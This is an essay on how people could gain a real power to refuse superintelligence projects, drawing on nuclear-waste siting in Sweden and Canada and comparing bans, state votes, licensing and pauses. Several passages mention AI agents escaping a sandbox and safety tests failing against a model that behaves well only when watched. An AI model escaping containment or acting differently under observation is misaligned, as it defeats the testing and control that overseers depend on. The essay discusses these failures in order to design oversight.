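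Precaution can also support both sides. The Saami Council's June 2021 letter appealed to the precautionary principle against solar geoengineering, while Caldeira thinks not studying geoengineering would be riskier. Someone could likewise call it precautionary to build superintelligence quickly, before a pandemic or a nuclear war. The principle is more useful if it requires anyone who wants to impose an irreversible danger to show either that the danger is small or that doing without the project would be more dangerous for the people exposed.

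Sometimes a developer could show the second. If an asteroid were about to destroy the Earth and only a risky AI system could deflect it, a majority could reasonably expose dissenters to that system, because they would otherwise die. Bostrom thinks ageing puts everyone in roughly this position. It does for a patient with weeks to live, but a healthy 20-year-old who refuses can expect several more decades, and humanity will survive even if people keep dying of old age. A majority may therefore ask the 20-year-old to pay higher taxes for medical research, but may not expose him or her to a substantial risk of extinction to speed up the cure.

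## What procedure would give a refusal real effect?

A rule against imposing a substantial risk of extinction protects people only if somebody can stop a project that breaks it. Sweden and Canada have let local communities refuse another kind of dangerous project, the permanent burial of spent nuclear fuel. In both countries, the search for a willing community took more than a decade.

### Sweden's municipal veto

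Swedish municipalities can veto certain hazardous installations, including nuclear waste repositories. Bråkenhielm (2014), in *Transparency, Consent, and Democracy*, explains that the government can override a veto in some cases of national interest. But SKB, the company responsible for Sweden's spent fuel, gave the municipality of Östhammar a stronger veto than the law did by publicly promising not to build a repository there if the municipality said no.

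In the early 1990s, SKB wrote to every municipality in Sweden to ask for volunteers. Voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, said no in referendums in 1995 and 1997. SKB dropped both and, according to *Stakeholder Involvement in Swedish Nuclear Waste Management* (2007), turned to communities that already hosted nuclear facilities. People there knew the industry well, though many probably also depended on it for work.

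SKB chose Östhammar in 2009 and applied for a permit in 2011. World Nuclear News' *Swedish government gives go-ahead for used fuel repository* reports that the radiation regulator and an environmental court gave the government their opinions in January 2018. SKB later supplied further documents that the court wanted. Östhammar's council voted only after this, in October 2020, and approved the repository 38 to 7. The government issued its permit in January 2022, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Sweden issues permits for spent fuel repository, encapsulation plant* (2022).

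The council could therefore read independent assessments before it decided. It also had its own committee and civil servants working on the repository, as a presentation published by the European Economic and Social Committee, or EESC (2024), shows. But SKB's application ran to about 10,000 pages, and Bråkenhielm asks how far local politicians, let alone the public, could give informed consent to it. Some council members wondered why the municipality was in such a hurry when reviewers had not yet reported on a relevant experiment (MKG's *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel*). Most residents seem to have been content with the plan, which 82% of respondents supported in that year's local poll (*Swedish community votes 'yes' for a Geological Disposal Facility*).

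### Canada's choice of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake

Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), a nonprofit set up by the nuclear electricity producers, started its search for a repository site in 2010. It promised to build only where it found informed and willing hosts, and considered only areas where at least one community had asked to learn more. NWMO's *The Nuclear Waste Management Organization selects site for Canada's deep geological repository* (2024) describes how studies and talks narrowed 22 interested communities to two areas, both in Ontario. One was between the town of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, and the other was around the municipality of South Bruce.

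Wabigoon Lake spent more than a decade studying the proposed repository under a "Learn More Agreement" with NWMO, according to World Nuclear News' *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation says yes to next phase of repository process*. NWMO also gave some municipalities money to hire consultants. Communities that left the search could receive a one-time payment, as Saugeen Times' *NWMO siting process continues in two areas* reports. The payment makes refusal easier for a poor town, which might otherwise agree just to get something for its years of effort.

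In 2024 Ignace held a vote open to residents aged 16 and over. World Nuclear News' *Canadian town declares willingness to host repository* gives the result as 495 in favour, 133 against and 12 abstentions. Yes votes came from 77% of those who took part, but slightly less than half of the estimated 1,035 people eligible. The council accepted the result unanimously in July. Wabigoon Lake said yes in November, and NWMO chose the site ten days later. South Bruce had also narrowly voted yes, but the Saugeen Ojibway Nation there had not decided (Sarnia News Today's *NWMO selects Ignace and Wabigoon Lake as hosts for repository* (2024)).

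Ignace gave up much of its freedom to object when it said yes. The Township of Ignace's *Hosting Agreement* bars the town from arguing that regulators should reject the repository, or supporting anyone who does. The town may still make truthful criticisms to regulators about aspects of the project. NWMO can add fuel from future reactors after hearing the town's comments, without asking for its consent again. The agreement should run until about 2174, and the town's promise never to say publicly that it doesn't support the project outlasts it. FPIC, which requires new consent at each phase, would not allow this.

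Wabigoon Lake kept more power because NWMO agreed that the nation would design and run its own assessment and approval process alongside the federal ones. In June 2026, however, Canadian ministers proposed listing the repository as a project of national interest. The government said a listing would shift regulators' focus "from 'whether' the project should proceed to 'how' it will proceed" (World Nuclear News, *Canadian repository put forward for federal support*, 2026). If that happens, it is unclear what a later refusal by Wabigoon Lake would achieve. The proposal is open for public comment until 15 January (NetNewsLedger, *Federal review of Revell nuclear repository designation remains open for comment*, 2026).

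Some neighbours never agreed. The nearby city of Dryden voted in October to oppose the listing (nuclear-news' *Canada* (2026)). We the Nuclear Free North, an alliance opposed to the repository, points out that the chiefs of Treaty 3, the territory around the site, passed a resolution against the project weeks before NWMO chose it. Bråkenhielm notes that an American commission on nuclear waste, which reported in 2012, also had trouble deciding where a "host community" ends.

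### Why a local veto doesn't scale up

Designers of an AI procedure could copy the independent advisers, the separate stages, the payments for leaving and the vote after the assessments. They couldn't copy the search for another site. When Malå said no, SKB went elsewhere and Malå no longer faced the risk. A country that refused superintelligence would still face the risk if a company built it elsewhere, so a refusal has to stop the project everywhere to have the same effect.

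NWMO could approach 22 communities and needed only one area to agree. If AI developers could choose among countries in the same way, the most permissive country would decide for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse.

The two problems also differ in what happens if everyone refuses. Spent fuel already exists, so if no town accepts it, it stays in temporary storage and the government has to keep looking. Nobody has to build superintelligence, so a procedure for AI can let a refusal stand, although people who might have benefited would lose something.

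### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in" (Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). More than 50,000 people signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Such a ban would make refusal the default, so nobody would have to object to a project to stop it. However, the statement doesn't specify who would certify that its conditions have been met.

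An international scientific panel could certify the first condition. The UN's panel on AI avoids recommending policies, but it could still report whether scientists agree. It would need rules about who counts as an expert, since many of the people who know most about frontier models work for their developers. It also shouldn't rely only on how many experts agree. If 90% of experts thought a system safe but the other 10% had found a specific flaw in the tests, the panel should want that flaw addressed.

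*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests signs that are easier to observe. Before lifting a ban, governments might look for a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems, established agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They might also require that a single, globally monitored project do the work.

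The second condition matters because scientists can estimate a risk but have no special authority to accept it for other people. A comment under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) cites a poll in which 64% of people thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Many of the 64% might change their minds if the scientific panel said yes, so polls of public support should take place after the panel reports and ask the same question in every country. Statistical agencies independent of developers could run these polls, and the law would have to define "strong" support in advance. A worldwide average would be a poor test, because enthusiasm in a few large countries could hide strong opposition elsewhere.

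*An International Agreement* leaves this condition out of its suggestions for lifting the ban. A council initially made up of the United States and China would govern the agreement, to keep it flexible by requiring fewer parties to modify it. That may be realistic, but only a refusal from the United States or China would be certain to count.

### Four designs compared

A ban until conditions are met puts the burden on the people who want to build. *An International Agreement* would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, require approval and monitoring above 10²², and leave smaller runs alone. But better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability about threefold each year. A run that needs 10²⁴ operations today would therefore need fewer than 10²² after

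ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years,

and could then escape monitoring. For this reason the agreement would also restrict some AI research, which its own drafters describe as normally a bad idea.

Requiring approval by a supermajority of states would give more countries a real say. If two-thirds of the UN's 193 members had to agree, 65 could block a project. The 65 smallest have about 1% of the world's people between them, and the 129 smallest, which could approve a project, have less than a tenth. Also requiring the approving states to have two-thirds of the world's population would prevent approval by such a small share of people. India and China, with about 35% of the population, could then block a project together. The United States, with about 4%, could not block one alone and might well refuse to join.

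Under licensing, a regulator would have to refuse permission until the developer had answered every reasoned objection. Ignace has a weak version of this. NWMO must explain why it rejects any of the town's comments on its applications, and the town can then raise those comments with the regulator. But the town can't sue over them, and NWMO decides what goes into the application. An AI regulator would need to judge the developer's answers itself, and a court would need to be able to review its decision. Licensing would let one person with a good argument stop a powerful company, but a billion people who refused without giving reasons might not be able to. *An International Agreement* rejects licensing as insufficient because regulators don't know how to align superintelligence either.

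The mildest design is a power to pause a project while someone reviews it. Pausing is technically possible, at least while humans control the system. OpenAI stopped training for a second time in September 2026 after its agents escaped a sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated, according to a headline on the same page as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Under a legal power to pause, someone other than the company would decide when to stop and resume. The power's effect then depends largely on what happens if the pause expires before the review is finished.

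### An illustration: one model under four designs

Suppose a developer wants to train a model that could do most AI research by itself, and estimates a 0.1% chance of humans losing control.

**Disclosure.** Before training, the developer gives a regulator all its safety evidence and publishes a version that lists what it has left out. Under a ban, the developer could not start the training run and could use the remaining steps only to apply to have the ban lifted.

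The regulator chooses two independent teams to assess the risk and pays them from a levy on all developers. One estimates the risk at 0.5% and the other at 5%. They disagree mainly about whether the safety tests would work on a model that recognizes them.

**Deliberation.** A citizens' assembly questions both teams for three months and recommends waiting.

Suppose two million people sign a petition that reads only "no". A group of scientists in Nairobi submits an objection arguing that the tests can't detect a model that behaves well only when watched, and proposes an experiment that could settle the matter.

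**Decision.** The four designs now give different results:

- The ban stays in place. Two competent teams disagree by a factor of ten, so there is no scientific consensus, and nobody needs to measure public support.
- In the vote of states, 120 countries with 70% of the world's people say yes. The project needs 129 countries, so it fails by nine. If the developer then wins over nine governments with cheap access to the model, it passes with the scientists' objection unanswered.
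- The licensing regulator refuses permission until the developer has run the experiment. The petition alone would not have stopped the project. If the results are good, the developer gets its licence even if most of the world is still opposed.
- The objection triggers a six-month pause, but the experiment takes nine months. If the pause expires automatically, training begins without an answer. If it lasts until the review is complete, it works much like licensing.

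**Reopening.** If the experiment goes well and both teams lower their estimates, the developer should be able to apply again under any of the designs. If the developer had instead received permission and the model escaped its test environment three months into training, a regulator with the power to pause could stop the run that day, whereas 193 governments might take months to vote. A supermajority scheme would therefore also need someone with emergency powers.

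Combining several procedures seems better than relying on any single one. Training of this kind could be banned by default, and a regulator would have to resolve reasoned objections before states could vote on lifting the ban. If they lifted it, there would still be an emergency power to pause training. Approval would be slow and difficult, which is reasonable for a decision that may be irreversible.

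### Developers and states outside the scheme

None of these designs would work for long if a rival could ignore them. *An International Agreement* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

The proposed remedy is to control the hardware. Frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips, and few companies can make them. Governments would track these chips, and anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. States that refused to join would face export controls, then sanctions, and possibly stronger measures. The plan's drafters concede that a secret state project might still succeed, and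 that governments might abandon the agreement if they feared such a project.

Enforcement also means coercing countries that never agreed to the ban. This is easier to defend than forcing a risk of extinction on them, because a state has no right to endanger everyone else. But the coalition should give those countries a fair share of the AI that remains legal, and a vote if they join. Otherwise the states already ahead in AI could use safety as an excuse to hold the others back.

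### Capture and delay

The Canadian search shows how a procedure can depend on the party that wants a yes. NWMO ran the process, paid the communities and negotiated an agreement that obliges Ignace to support the repository. Research Money's *Selecting Canada's nuclear waste disposal site* quotes Rumina Velshi, a former head of the nuclear regulator, as saying that Canada "is setting the world standard" in public engagement. It also reports the view that the industry-led process was badly flawed and manipulative. Both views could be partly right, since people in Ignace and Wabigoon Lake had years to learn and could say no.

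For AI, a levy would let a public body pay for assessors and objectors without the developer choosing them. Northwatch (2026) notes that the federal review of the Canadian repository offers funding to participants, including critics. A company might file objections just to slow down a competitor, so objectors should have to disclose who pays them and say what evidence would answer their concern.

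Delay is harder to avoid. Nearly 11 years passed between SKB's application and its permit. During a delay that long, AI developers would build many generations of models, and people who might have been cured would die. Deadlines for assessors and objectors would help, but automatic approval when a deadline passed would reward a developer for submitting 10,000 pages that nobody could read in time. If a project carries a risk of extinction, it should wait until the reviewers finish, and the developer should be able to ask a court to intervene if they are stalling.

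### Can companies agree to stop?

Developers might try to avoid these procedures by promising one another to respect a refusal, but in the United States that could be illegal. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them. Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the case centres on Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown on 12 September, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the same day. The subscribers argue that this amounted to an agreement between competitors that would make their subscriptions less valuable.

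They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation. A developer could therefore copy SKB and promise on its own not to go ahead without consent, but its rivals could carry on. Amodei had anticipated the problem and wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them.

A ban, licence or pause imposed by law largely avoids this difficulty, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. The subscribers' lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill us all if safety is left to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. He has a point, even though his clients are suing over a slowdown. A few executives have no more authority to set the pace of AI for everyone by agreeing to slow down than by racing. However, a subscriber who gets a worse chatbot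 loses much less than someone killed by a system they had refused.
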